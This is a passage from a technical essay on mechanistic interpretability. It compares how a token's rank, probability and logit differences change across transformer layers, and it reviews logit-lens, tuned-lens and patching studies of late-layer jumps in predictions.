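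Yu and colleagues' rule that tokens with large scores in the added vector gain probability has exceptions. In the five-write example, "London" has the second-largest boost in the vocabulary but loses probability from the third write onwards. A token gains probability only if its boost exceeds $T$, which depends on the probabilities before the write.

Using zero as the dividing line affects one of Geva and colleagues' main findings, that MLPs build predictions by promoting tokens rather than eliminating them. They ran a 24-layer GPT-2 and a 16-layer model on 2,000 text samples and examined the ten vectors with the most weight in each layer. In GPT-2, when an MLP moved the model's eventual answer into first place, these vectors gave it an average score of 1.3. When an MLP pushed a token out of first place, its average score was only 0.1. They took this to suggest that the model was not eliminating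 such tokens directly.

This is plausible, since a token with no boost loses probability whenever the other tokens' boosts raise $T$ above zero. But only the differences between tokens' scores matter, so a score near zero isn't necessarily neutral. The average also covers only ten of the 4,096 vectors, and those ten usually have about 5% of the total weight. If each of the others contributed 0.01 nats, together they would add about 41 nats. A firmer test would compare the token's total boost from the whole MLP with the total boosts of other tokens.

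*Sharing Matters* (Wang, Haddow and colleagues, 2024) still applies the rule, using it on neurons in multilingual models and treating a negative score for the correct answer as lowering its probability. But other evidence supports the paper's conclusion that the most important neurons are those active in all ten languages. Switching off these neurons, about 10% of the total, cut one model's accuracy on a German reasoning test from 41.8% to 3.5%.

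### How to explain a competitor's gain

With access to a model's logits, one can check what happened as follows:

1. Compute all the logits before and after the write, applying the final normalisation both times, and convert them to probabilities.
2. List the top ten tokens before the write and the top ten after it. Add the promoted token if it is missing, and group all other tokens as "the rest".
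3. For each listed token, record both probabilities and the boost, which is the logit after the write minus the logit before.
4. Calculate $T$ by taking any listed token's boost and subtracting the change in its log-probability. Every token should give the same answer, apart from rounding.
5. Calculate the weighted mean boost over the whole vocabulary, using the probabilities before the write. If the boosts are small and the mean is close to $T$, the small-change form is a good guide to how much each competitor took.
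6. Compare the boosts of the promoted token and the competitor with $T$ and with each other.

Both lists in step 2 are necessary because a token with a large boost may start far below the top ten. Taking the boosts from the logits in step 3 also accounts for the write's effect on the final normalisation.

The rest of the tokens can also be given a single effective boost as a group, even though their logits may have changed by different amounts. This boost equals $T$ plus the change in the logarithm of their combined probability. It is zero in the examples above but can be any number in a real model, and it is a better baseline than zero for judging the other boosts.

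If the competitor gained more percentage points than the promoted token despite a smaller boost, the cause was its higher starting probability. If the competitor's boost was larger, that boost contributed to its larger gain. Recalculating the promoted token's probability with the competitor's boost set equal to that of the remaining tokens shows how much the competitor's extra boost lowered it. In the example where "Paris" fell from 5% to 2.0%, it would have risen to 8.0% without the extra boost to "London".

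## Reading rank and probability together across layers

Across layers, a token's rank under the logit lens often improves from the thousands to single digits while its probability stays near zero. The rank then stops changing just as the probability starts to rise. This happens because rank improves each time the token's logit passes another token's, but a large probability requires the exponential of its logit to exceed the sum of the exponentials of all the other logits.

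### What a rank implies about probability

For a token at rank $r$, $r-1$ other tokens are at least as probable, so its probability is at most $1/r$. This limit is 50% at rank 2 and 10% at rank 10, so a token with more than 50% must rank first. But a token can rank first with a much lower probability, in principle barely more than 0.002% in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

A token takes the lead when its logit reaches that of its strongest competitor. Its probability at that point depends on how the other tokens share the remaining probability. If the competitor accounts for a share $q$ of the summed exponentials of all the other tokens' logits, the new leader's probability is $q/(1+q)$. This is about 50% when the competitor accounts for nearly all of that sum, but it can be 1% when thousands of tokens share it.

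### A toy model with 50,000 tokens

Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens whose logits are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 nats. One token starts at the mean and gains 2 nats in each of eight layers, while the other logits stay fixed.

A token's rank is one plus the number of tokens ahead of it. If the token is $x$ nats above the mean, its expected rank is $1 + V(1-\Phi(x/\sigma))$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\Phi$ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given number of standard deviations. After two layers, for example, the token is two standard deviations above the mean. About 2.3% of tokens are still ahead of it, so its rank is about 1,100.

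For the probability, we need the sum $S$ of the other tokens' exponentials. The average exponential of a normally distributed logit with mean $\mu$ is $e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}$, so

$$\ln S \approx \mu + \ln V + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}$$

Here $\ln V$ is 10.8 and $\sigma^2/2$ is 2, so the combined weight of the other tokens is 12.8 nats above the mean. With this many tokens, the actual sum typically differs from the estimate by only about 3%. The token's log-odds are therefore $x - 12.8$.

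| Layer | Nats above mean | Rank | Probability | Log-probability | Logit minus strongest competitor's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 25,000 | 0.0003% | −12.8 | −8.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 7,900 | 0.002% | −10.8 | −6.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1,100 | 0.015% | −8.8 | −4.4 |
| 3 | 6 | 70 | 0.11% | −6.8 | −2.4 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 or 3 | 0.8% | −4.8 | −0.4 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 5.6% | −2.9 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 12 | 1 | 31% | −1.2 | 3.6 |
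| 7 | 14 | 1 | 76% | −0.3 | 5.6 |
| 8 | 16 | 1 | 96% | −0.04 | 7.6 |

The first four layers raise the token's rank by nearly 25,000 places but add less than one percentage point of probability, while the last three add 90 points without changing its rank. The strongest of the other tokens is typically about 8.4 nats above the mean, so our token ranks first once it passes that level, where its probability is only 1.2%. It needs another 4.4 nats, or more than two layers, to reach 50%.

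*Top-nσ* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) derives a formula for how this weight is spread among normally distributed logits. By this formula, half of the weight belongs to tokens with logits above $\mu+\sigma^2$, which here is 4 nats above the mean. About 1,100 tokens are in that range. After layer 2, only those tokens still rank above ours, but their combined weight is thousands of times its weight.

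### How realistic the toy model is

Tang and colleagues developed a sampling method based on the shape of real logit distributions. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they found that most tokens' logits followed a roughly normal curve, while a few outliers held most of the probability. The top logit stayed more than 10 standard deviations above the mean as the model generated text. The toy model's token ends at 8, so its final lead is not unusually large.

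*Out-of-Vocabulary Sampling Boosts Speculative Decoding* (Timor, Mamou and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-2's logits had standard deviations of about 2 to 4, with more extreme values than in a normal distribution. A few strong competitors can then hold most of the remaining weight, so a token has a higher probability when it reaches first place, and its probability lags less behind its rank. A larger standard deviation also reduces this lag. Raising it from 2 to 3 nats reduces the logit increase needed to get from first place to 50% probability from 4.4 nats to less than 3.

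Those measurements describe final logits. At intermediate layers, the assumption that the other tokens' logits stay fixed is doubtful. *TRACE* (2026) reports that lens distributions there are visibly broader than the final one. In six recent models, *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) finds that entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, first rises with depth and then falls. Real layers also change a token's logit by unequal amounts. The toy model shows only that rank can improve before probability does even when the changes are equal.

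### Idioms in GPT-2 and BERT

Early evidence of this pattern comes from *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (Haviv, Cohen and colleagues, 2022). They studied how models recall memorised text, using idioms because one such as "make a mountain out of a molehill" has only one plausible last word. They removed idioms that were too short or whose ending a model could guess from part of the phrase, which left 814. They tested two sizes of GPT-2 and two of BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, and counted an idiom as memorised if the model completed it correctly. GPT-2 medium had memorised 364 and GPT-2 large 392.

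Haviv and colleagues tracked the rank and probability of each model's final prediction through the layers. For memorised idioms in GPT-2 large, the average rank started at around 3,000 and improved until layer 20 of 36, while the average probability stayed below 10%. The probability then climbed steeply. In all four models, the final probability was above 60% for memorised idioms, compared with about 20% for idioms the models had not memorised and for short passages from Wikipedia. The researchers call the first phase candidate promotion and the second confidence boosting.

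The curves alone can't establish that early and late layers function differently, although these names suggest it. The toy model has the same two phases even though each of its layers does exactly the same thing.

The researchers' interventions are better evidence. They took 100 memorised idioms and switched off parts of the MLPs in up to three consecutive layers of GPT-2 medium. This often changed the predicted word when done in the first ten layers or so, but rarely in the upper layers, where it could still lower the word's probability considerably. The toy model doesn't predict this difference, since removing any three of its eight pushes leaves the token in first place with a probability of 5.6%. However, changing an early layer also changes the input to every later one, so the intervention may damage GPT-2's general processing of the text rather than recall specifically. Switching off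 most of the first layer's MLP changed the prediction for every idiom.

The average rank also hides a lot of variation between idioms. When Haviv and colleagues sorted GPT-2 medium's memorised idioms into seven groups by the shape of their curves, 55% fell into a group whose final word already ranked well at the start. The large fall in average rank therefore comes mostly from a minority of the idioms, whereas the probability rose sharply in all seven groups.

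### Rank curves in newer models

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, traced token ranks through the layers of GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They read each layer with the tuned lens, which uses a fitted map, instead of the plain logit lens. In Pythia-6.9B, one of the ten most frequent tokens ranked first more than 75% of the time in the first layer and about a third of the time at the end. Later layers replaced about 80% of these early top-ranked tokens.

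The layer at which the final prediction first reached rank 1 depended on the type of word. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" reached rank 1 around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. When the answer to a factual question was three tokens long, the first, second and third tokens reached rank 1 in Pythia at about layers 27, 20 and 12. The first token came latest, presumably because it largely determines the tokens that follow.

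A token that reaches a given rank at one layer may fall below it at a later one. *Darkness Visible* (2026) followed the correct next token through a 12-layer model at 204,800 positions. Under the tuned lens, the correct token ranked first at some layer in 47% of cases but ranked first at the end in only 39%, so in 8% of cases it reached the top rank and then lost it. Because tokens can fall back in this way, Gupta and colleagues also recorded the last time that a token crossed each rank threshold, and found similar patterns.

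The choice of lens also affects the curves. *Darkness Visible* reports that, after six layers, the correct token ranks first 8.6% of the time with the plain logit lens and 16.2% with the tuned lens. Comparing how early the correct answer appears in two models is therefore only fair if both curves use the same kind of lens.

#### Collecting options and choosing between them

Gupta and colleagues also gave the models questions with a fixed set of answers. These included MMLU, a general-knowledge test with options A to D, and a sentiment task with the answers "positive" and "negative". In the first half of the layers, the valid options rose to the top ranks of the whole vocabulary. In the second half, they competed for first place.

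An activation-patching experiment supports this account without relying on a lens. The researchers copied the residual vector from a sentiment question into the same layer of an MMLU question. The model still answered with a letter from A to D when they did this in an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it after the options had reached the top of the ranking.

*The Hard Decision Layer* ranks only the four options, so it can show the second stage but not the first. It tracks the average rank of the option that the model finally chooses and looks for the layer where that rank improves most steeply. The researchers tested four models on 100 questions from each of four datasets. The results for CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, were as follows.

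| Model | Steepest layer | Average rank before | Average rank at that layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 25 of 36 | 2.42 | 1.01 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Llama | 18 of 32 | 2.54 | 1.52 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Granite | 32 of 40 | 2.45 | 1.73 | 30% | 56% | 72% |
| Mistral | 20 of 32 | 1.97 | 1.36 | 45% | 68% | 76% |

An option ranked at random among four has an average rank of 2.5, so Qwen goes from near chance to an almost final choice in one layer. The other three models change less abruptly, and their accuracy continues to improve afterward. The steepest change occurs at the same layer across all four datasets for Qwen and Mistral, and across three of them for Llama and Granite. This consistency is stronger evidence of a decision, because every curve has a steepest point and finding one isn't evidence by itself.

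Rank among four options also doesn't measure the size of the change. Suppose the logits of A, B, C and D are 3.0, 3.1, 2.9 and 2.8. Raising C by 0.3 nats moves it from third to first, but its share of the four options' probability rises only from 24% to 29%. All four could also rank thousands of places down in the full vocabulary.

### The order in which top tokens settle

A token in first place at some layer may stay there through all the remaining layers. Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Beyond The Top-1*, extended this idea to the second, third and lower places. A place settles at the layer after which its token no longer changes. They ran GPT2-XL on 60,000 tokens of news text and kept only cases where first place had settled by 85% of the way through the model. On average, first place settled before second, second before third, and so on down to fifth. They found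 the same tendency in an image classifier and, for the first three places, in the speech model Whisper.

The paper proposes that the model works on one place in the ranking at a time and moves to the next when that place is settled. A simple classifier predicted from a layer's vector which place GPT2-XL was working on under this hypothesis, with 91% accuracy against 20% by chance. Another experiment used two positions in a text where the model predicts the same word, but the prediction settles at different layers. Copying the vector from the early-settling position into an earlier layer of the other position often made the top-ranked word settle at that layer.

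The spacing of the logits offers a simpler explanation. Among 50,000 normally distributed logits with a standard deviation of 2, the expected gap is about 0.44 nats between first and second place, 0.23 between second and third, and 0.10 between fifth and sixth. Small changes in the later layers will therefore keep reordering the lower places after first place has settled, with no need for a switch. The copying result also fits this explanation, because the copied vector already ranks the right word first. Lioubashevski and colleagues found that the top four places settled in order even in an untrained GPT2-XL with random weights. They interpret this as evidence that the mechanism is built into the architecture, but it also suggests that much of the ordering needs no learned decision procedure.

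The layer at which a token's rank settles can still be informative. When GPT2-XL's top prediction was wrong, its second-ranked token was right 32% of the time if second place had settled at least seven layers before the output, but only 17% of the time if it was decided in the last layer. In newer models, even first place often settles late. *Dancing Tokens* reports that most of the six models it studied settle on their output token deep in the network.

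### The weaknesses of rank

A plot of a token's rank across layers doesn't show how far its probability is from the top token's. *Density Field State Space Models* (2026) tracks the rank of correct answers through a version of Mamba-2, a non-transformer language model, and finds that the names of capital cities level off at ranks 3 to 5. By the $1/r$ rule, their probability is at most 33% at rank 3 and 20% at rank 5, but it could also be a tiny fraction of a percent.

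When many tokens have nearly equal logits, a small increase in one token's logit raises its rank a lot. At the start of the toy model, adding 0.1 nats to the token's logit moves it past about 1,000 others and raises its probability from 0.00027% to 0.00030%. At layer 4, the same increase moves it up a third of a place on average. A fall from rank 9,000 to rank 10,000 in an early layer may therefore reflect only a very small change in logit and probability.

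Once a token ranks first, its rank cannot improve, though its probability can still rise. Haviv and colleagues trained classifiers to tell memorised idioms from others. For GPT-2 medium, classifiers using the word's probability at every layer reached 85% accuracy, against 63% for those using its ranks. Using both was slightly less accurate than using probabilities alone. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used lens readings to predict whether six models had answered trivia questions correctly. The most useful readings were the entropy and the negative log-probability of the output token at the last layer. That token's rank is of little use there because it is nearly always 1.

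Which token the curve follows also matters. Rathi (2026), in *LayerLens*, tracked the correct next word through GPT-2 and Qwen3-0.6B. When its rank improved only in the last quarter of the layers, the prediction was wrong 86% of the time. Rathi's score based on such curves also predicted errors slightly better than the final probability did. But nobody knows the correct word when a model is in use, and a curve that follows it already contains part of the answer, because a correct word that has spent several layers near the top is more likely to rank first in the final layer. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by following the word the model produces.

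Rathi divides each rank by the vocabulary size to compare models with different vocabularies. This makes sense in the middle of the ranking but not at the top. The top 1% contains about 500 tokens in GPT-2 and 1,500 in Qwen3, whereas rank 1 means the same thing in both. The difference between ranks 1 and 2 is also too small to see on this scale.

### When probability moves and rank does not

In the last four layers of the toy model, the token's probability rises from 5.6% to 96% while it stays in first place. Temperature, a setting that divides all the logits by the same number before softmax, also changes the probabilities without changing their order, as Tang and colleagues point out. In the four-token example about the capital of France, "Paris" has a probability of 64% at the normal temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, every logit difference doubles and "Paris" rises to 87%, but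 all four ranks stay the same.

A layer can also raise the top token's probability without changing the token ranking, through the final normalisation. If the layer cancels a part of the residual vector that has no direct effect on the logits, the normalisation divides by a smaller number and all the logit differences grow.

A token's probability can also fall while its rank stays the same. Haviv and colleagues repeated their experiment on 786 facts that GPT-2 medium completed correctly. The average probability of the predicted word fell from 62% to 21% over the last two layers, even though that word was the model's final top choice. They suspected that other good answers were gaining probability. In 82 of the 100 cases they checked by hand, the top five tokens included more than one correct continuation.

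A token's rank and probability can move in opposite directions. If one token goes from 20% to 25% while another goes from 10% to 30%, the first token's probability rises by five percentage points, but it drops one place in rank.

### How to plot and read the curves

As Lincroft and colleagues describe, researchers usually present lens results as a grid of layers and positions, with the top token and one number in each cell. That number may be a probability, a rank or an entropy. For a close look at a single prediction, three curves above the same layer axis are more useful:

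1. Choose the token to follow and say whether it is the correct answer or the model's own final choice. Apply the same lens at every layer and keep all the logits.
2. Plot the rank on a logarithmic scale with 1 at the top, so that moving from 1,000 to 100 takes as much space as moving from 10 to 1. State which tokens the ranking includes and whether it starts at 1 or, as in Haviv and colleagues' work, at 0.
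3. Plot the log-probability below it. Label a few values with ordinary percentages, since these show how much the prediction would change in practice.
4. Plot the logit difference between the token and one named competitor, usually the strongest other token at the last layer. Keep the same competitor throughout.
5. For a set of prompts, draw the individual curves faintly behind the median. If a token is first in nine prompts and 10,000th in the tenth, its mean rank is about 1,000 and its median rank is 1.

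In the toy model, the rank curve drops quickly and goes flat at layer 5. The log-probability rises by almost exactly 2 nats per layer until then, and levels off as it approaches zero. Only the logit difference is a straight line throughout, because each layer adds the same amount to it. In real models, the three curves can disagree in several ways.

| Rank | Log-probability | Logit difference | Likely reading |
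|---|---|---|---|
| Improves by thousands | Rises slightly | Rises slightly | The token passed a crowd of near-ties |
| Stays at 1 | Flat, close to zero | Rises | The token is still pulling ahead, but its log-probability has saturated |
| Stays the same | Rises | Flat | The token and the competitor are both gaining from the rest |
| Stays at 1 | Falls | Falls | The competitor is catching up |
| Gets worse | Rises | Falls | Both are gaining, and the competitor has overtaken the token |

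A fixed competitor can be a poor choice for the early layers, where it may be as unlikely as the token itself. In that case, it helps to add a second line showing the gap between the token and the most likely other token at each layer. This line crosses zero exactly when the token becomes the most likely one. It can also bend when one competitor replaces another, so those layers are worth marking on the plot.

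## Testing whether a late-layer jump marks a new computation

A late-layer jump is a steep rise in a token's logit-lens probability over the last few layers. This rise can appear even when the last layers do only what earlier layers already did, so the jump alone does not show that the output was determined there. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes lens readings as revealing when and where a model commits to an output, though it adds that they are correlational, not causal.

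### Four explanations

The simplest explanation for a late jump in probability is that the logit rose steadily. In the 50,000-token toy model, every layer added 2 nats to the logit, but the last three layers produced 90 percentage points of the rise in probability. On a plot of probability, the early layers therefore appear to do almost nothing.

Alternatively, one late layer may make an unusually large write. A token could stay at 0.25% probability through most of the model, then gain 8 nats in a single layer and reach 88%. People who speak of a late decision usually mean something like this.

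Scaling up all the logits can also produce a jump. This multiplies every logit difference by the same factor, as lowering the temperature does, and makes the distribution sharper. Some neurons seem to act mainly in this way. If we multiply the toy model's final logits by 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the top token's probability is 0.1%, 3.5%, 51% and 96%, respectively, and no token changes rank.

Finally, the earlier layers may already contain the answer in a form the logit lens cannot decode until a late layer converts it, as when GPT-2 copies "plasma".

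| Explanation | Logit difference | Log-probability | Rank | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gains | Rises in a straight line | Rises steadily, then levels off | Often reaches 1 before the jump | Falls as the probability rises |
| One large late write | Flat, then a step | A step at the same layer | Can improve by thousands in one layer | Usually falls at the same layer |
| Rise in logit scale | Grows in proportion to every other difference | Rises for the top token | Stays the same for every token | Falls, even among the other tokens |
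| Unreadable earlier layers | Erratic or small, then a step | Low or erratic, then a step | Poor or erratic, then good | High or low before the step |

If a token's probability rises suddenly, a sudden fall in entropy adds little further evidence of a new computation. In the toy model, where all eight layers do the same thing, the first five lower the entropy by about 0.3 nats and the last three by 8. Most of the entropy comes from uncertainty among the other tokens, and it disappears only when they lose probability.

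It is hard to distinguish steady gains from a rise in scale using only one token's curve. In the rescaling example, the top token's log-odds rise almost linearly (−6.9, −3.3, 0.1, 3.2), as they would with steady gains. Comparing the logits of other tokens distinguishes the two, because a rise in scale increases the difference between "London" and "the", while layers that only promote "Paris" leave it unchanged.

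A late-layer jump can occur because a layer computes the answer and adds it in one large write, or because a layer translates an answer that was already present in a format the unembedding can't read. Both can produce identical curves on all four measures, because the translating layer also makes a large write in the direction that the unembedding reads. Distinguishing them takes a different lens or an intervention.

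### A straight line through Llama-7B

Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, produced a late rise in probability without using any of the layers in between. They wanted to know why ranking neurons by their effect on probability picked out only the deepest layers. Their data were 3,141 questions whose answer was a language, capital, country, colour, number or month, and for which Llama-7B ranked the correct answer in its top ten and above all other words of the same type. The procedure had four steps:

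1. For each question, take the vector that enters the first layer at the last position and the vector that leaves the last layer.
2. Draw a straight line between the two vectors and divide it into 60 equal steps.
3. At each point on the line, apply the unembedding and softmax, and record the correct answer's probability and log-probability.
4. Average the curves over all the questions.

The log-probability rose almost linearly from step 0 to step 40 and more slowly after that. Most of the rise in probability came between steps 40 and 60. No layer computed anything along the line, but someone who mistook the steps for layers would conclude that the model computed the answer in the last third of its layers.

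The formula in the paper leaves out the final normalisation, so each logit changes by the same amount at every step. Let $d_j$ be the total change in the logit of token $j$ along the line, and let $t$ run from 0 to 1. The curvature of the correct answer's log-probability is then

$$\frac{d^2 \ln p}{dt^2} = -\sum_j p_j\,(d_j-\bar d)^2$$

where $\bar d$ is the probability-weighted mean of the changes, as before. The right-hand side is never positive, so the gain in log-probability per step can shrink but can't grow. This gives a useful test for real layers. If a token's log-probability rises faster and faster during a jump, the layers were not all making the same write. The test is only approximate for the logit lens, because the final normalisation rescales each layer's vector differently.

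The rising threshold seen in the five-write example may explain why the log-probability slowed after step 40, since other tokens' logits also rise along the line. Saturation near 100% is probably not the main reason, because the correct answers had an average final probability of only 21.5%.

The average may also hide much steeper curves. If the probability jumps at step 45 for one question and step 55 for another, the average rises gradually between those steps. The experiment proves that a late rise in probability doesn't require a late computation, but it doesn't show that Llama-7B's own layers move the vector along a straight line.

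*DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely logits follow a straight line across layers in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each of the 50 tokens with the highest final logits, it fitted a line to the token's logit from some middle layer to the last. In Llama-3.1-8B, the lines explained about 90% of the variation when the fit covered only the last few layers, but much less when it included earlier ones. The high figure is partly due to fitting so few layers, since a line always fits two points perfectly and often fits three well. The poor fit over longer stretches suggests that steady gains are at best a rough description of how logits change across a whole model.

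### The Eiffel Tower in GPT-2 medium

In their Eiffel Tower experiment, Heimersheim and Nanda plot several measures besides log-probability. The experiment uses activation patching, which replaces activations in one run with those from another. Unlike lens readings, the curves therefore show how the model's final output depends on the patched layer.

Around layer 17, the logit difference between the correct and incorrect answers rises modestly, but the probability of the correct answer jumps, then levels off after layer 18. The correct answer's rank changes most around layer 15, where it moves into second and then first place, and barely changes elsewhere. Someone looking for a decision would therefore pick layer 15 from the rank curve alone but layer 17 from the probability curve alone.

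Every output in this experiment came from the model's own later layers and unembedding, so the jump isn't caused by a lens that can't decode earlier layers. The modest rise at layer 17 may still be worth explaining, but the probability curve greatly exaggerates how much it differs from the changes around it.

### Jumps during fine-tuning

*Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Prakash and Dontabhaktuni, 2026) describes similar jumps over training steps instead of layers. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni fine-tuned five small models, with 70 to 410 million parameters, on ten hand-picked sentences. The correct last word of each sentence has a near-synonym that competes with it. For example, the correct word to complete "She watched thirty years of hard work reduced to" is "ashes", and the competitor is "rubble".

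The jumps are in a score that combines probabilities with the similarity of token embeddings:

$$\Phi = \sum_i p_i\,(G_{ig}^2 - G_{ic}^2)$$

Here $G_{ig}$ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of token $i$ and the correct word $g$, and $G_{ic}$ is the similarity between the embeddings of $i$ and the competitor $c$. A token's probability counts in favour of the correct word if its embedding is more similar to the correct word's embedding than to the competitor's.

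In SmolLM-360M, the score for "longing", which competes with "yearning", barely moved until the ninth training step, when the probability of "longing" rose from about 50% to 95% and the score jumped with it. The paper reports that the logit gap between the two words rose by only 0.009 at that step and concludes that the discontinuity comes entirely from softmax.

These numbers do not support the conclusion. Raising a probability from 50% to 95% takes a log-odds increase of 2.9 nats, but an increase of 0.009 nats can add at most about 0.2 percentage points. Some of the model's logits must therefore have changed by much more in that step. The reported gap was calculated from embeddings rescaled to unit length, so it isn't the difference between the model's actual logits. The reported score of 0.95 after the jump is also impossible under the definition, which allows about 0.3 for two words this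 similar.

The experiments with frozen embeddings are more informative. The researchers used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Sharp jumps still appeared for several sentences in Pythia-70M and for all ten in LLaMA-3.2-1B, a larger model added for this test. The number of sentences with sharp jumps fell from nine to zero in SmolLM-360M and from ten to zero in GPT-2-medium. The paper doesn't explain the LLaMA result. Where the jumps persisted, changes to the embeddings can't have caused them. But training still changed the unembedding's input vector, and that change may have been sudden.

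The paper also describes silent failures, in which the training loss falls but the correct word never overtakes its competitor. This can easily happen because the loss is just the negative log-probability of the correct word. If that word rises from 5% to 20% while the competitor rises from 30% to 50%, the loss falls by 1.4 nats.

The three failures that the paper analyses in Pythia-70M, for "longing", "relief" and "terror", are failures on the overlap score. When the researchers removed the competitor and redistributed its probability proportionally among the other words, the correct word's probability rose by about 1% of its value or less. The competitor therefore held no more than about 1.5% of the probability, compared with 6% to 12% for the correct word, so the correct word already led by ordinary rank.

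Prakash and Dontabhaktuni limit their claims to competition between near-synonyms and warn against applying their numbers to training in general. Their work is only an analogy for jumps across layers, but it illustrates that a score computed from probabilities can change suddenly without a sudden change in what the network has learned.

### The tuned lens

The logit lens reads an intermediate vector as if all the later layers added nothing. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out two problems with this. The later layers may add something that is far from zero even on average, and different layers may represent the same feature in different ways. The tuned lens corrects for both with a fitted map for each layer:

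$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ changes the coordinates, and the vector $b_\ell$ stands in for the average contribution of the later layers. The researchers keep the model fixed and train each map to match the model's final distribution rather than the correct next word, so training doesn't reward the map for learning facts that the model hasn't learned.

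The plain lens can fail badly. On an example text, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, while the tuned lens did. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the plain lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. The plain lens was also biased towards certain tokens. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average predictions differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B differ by less than 0.01 bits.

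Belrose and colleagues also found that the statistics of the residual vectors often change sharply at the final layer. A lens built for the final layer may therefore decode the layer before it incorrectly, and this error would create a jump at the end of a curve. The tuned lens's predictions were closer to the final distribution and tended to approach it smoothly.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* tested whether the lens reads features that the model uses. It identified the directions in the residual stream that most affected the lens's output, then measured how much removing each one changed the model's output. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, directions with a larger effect on the lens also tended to have a larger effect on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This is better evidence than a smooth curve, which one would expect from any method trained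 to predict the final answer.

If a late jump disappears under the tuned lens, the plain lens probably decoded the earlier layers incorrectly. But the tuned lens's learned map may instead be predicting an answer that the model hasn't yet computed. A vector that contains "France" and "capital" may be enough for the map to predict "Paris", even if a later layer does the lookup. If the jump remains, the answer may still have been present earlier in a form that no single matrix can decode.

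The tuned lens also makes it harder to attribute a change to a particular layer. Each layer has its own map, so the change from one reading to the next includes the difference between the maps as well as the layer's write. The tuned lens is therefore best used for finding when an answer becomes readable, and the plain unembedding for dividing the final logit among writes.

The two lenses sometimes agree on which layers improve the prediction fastest. *Darkness Visible* reports that, under both lenses, the share of positions where GPT-2 Small ranks the correct token first grows by about 1 to 2 percentage points per layer in the early layers and by 5 to 6 per layer in layers 7 to 9. The faster growth in those layers of GPT-2 Small is therefore not just an artifact of the plain lens.

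### A claim of late decision

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) investigates why a model gives an answer that its instructions forbid. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts that each had one expected word as the answer, both with and without an instruction not to use that word. A prompt counts as a failure if the forbidden word appears in the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely token.

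Under the plain lens, the word's probability stays near zero in layers 0 to 21 in both failures and successes. The two curves rise and separate in the last six layers, 22 to 27. Among prompts where the word had a probability of at least 80% without the instruction, its average final probability with the instruction is 86% in failures and 22% in successes. Rana infers that in the early layers the model has not yet "decided" and the word is not yet activated.

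The plain lens gives the word almost no probability before layer 22, but the earlier layers may still contribute to the prediction. A token that goes from 0.0001% to 1% gains 9.2 nats of log-probability, yet the rise would be almost invisible on the plot. Two curves at 0.001% and 0.1% would also seem to overlap, although they are 4.6 nats apart. Plotting log-probability or rank would reveal such differences, and a tuned lens would help show whether the plain lens was missing the word.

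#### Contributions from the last layer

Rana also calculates how much each component adds to the word's final logit, using the model's actual final divisor. Because these contributions are in logits, the shape of the softmax curve can't exaggerate them. For the same group of prompts, the last layer contributes the following amounts under the instruction.

| Outcome | MLP | Attention |
|---|---|---|
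| Success | +9.7 | −1.2 |
| Failure | +12.4 | −0.8 |

The MLP contributions are large and grow sharply towards the last layer. Without the instruction, they are nearly the same for both outcomes. With it, the last layer gives the word 3.2 nats more in failures than in successes. This is close to the 3.1 nats of log-odds needed to go from 22% to 86%. The match may be partly luck, because average probabilities don't convert exactly to average log-odds and other layers contribute too.

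The calculation makes it less likely that the jump comes only from steady logit gains crossing the steep part of softmax. However, it tracks only the forbidden word's logit, so an MLP that raised every logit by 9 nats would also score +9 without changing any probability. Comparing the word's logit with that of a named alternative would remove this problem. The MLP may also be translating or amplifying an answer that was already present rather than computing a new one.

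#### Patching the residual stream

Rana's patching experiment gives more direct evidence about timing. For 250 prompts, half of them failures, Rana takes the residual vector at the answer position after one layer and replaces it with the vector from the run without the instruction. In layers 0 to 17, this changes the word's probability by less than one percentage point.

In failures, it lowers the probability by 5 to 14 points in layers 20 to 23. The vector at layers 20 and 21 therefore already carries something that affects the answer, even though the lens curves are still near zero. The effect is about as large there as after the last layer, 11 to 14 points, so the large MLP write in layer 27 seems to build on an existing difference.

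In successes, the results suggest a later computation. Patching raises the word's probability by at most 7 percentage points at any layer up to 25, by 24 at layer 26 and by 38 at layer 27. The 38-point rise is the full effect of the instruction on these prompts. It isn't evidence about layer 27, because replacing the vector after the last layer must reproduce the other run's output exactly.

At layer 25, the vector at the answer position comes entirely from the run without the instruction, but the last two layers still suppress the word. They can only do this by attending to earlier positions, which still contain the instruction. This is good evidence of late suppression, and it doesn't depend on the lens. The size of the suppression in log-odds is uncertain because Rana measures it in probability.

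### Late layers that make large changes

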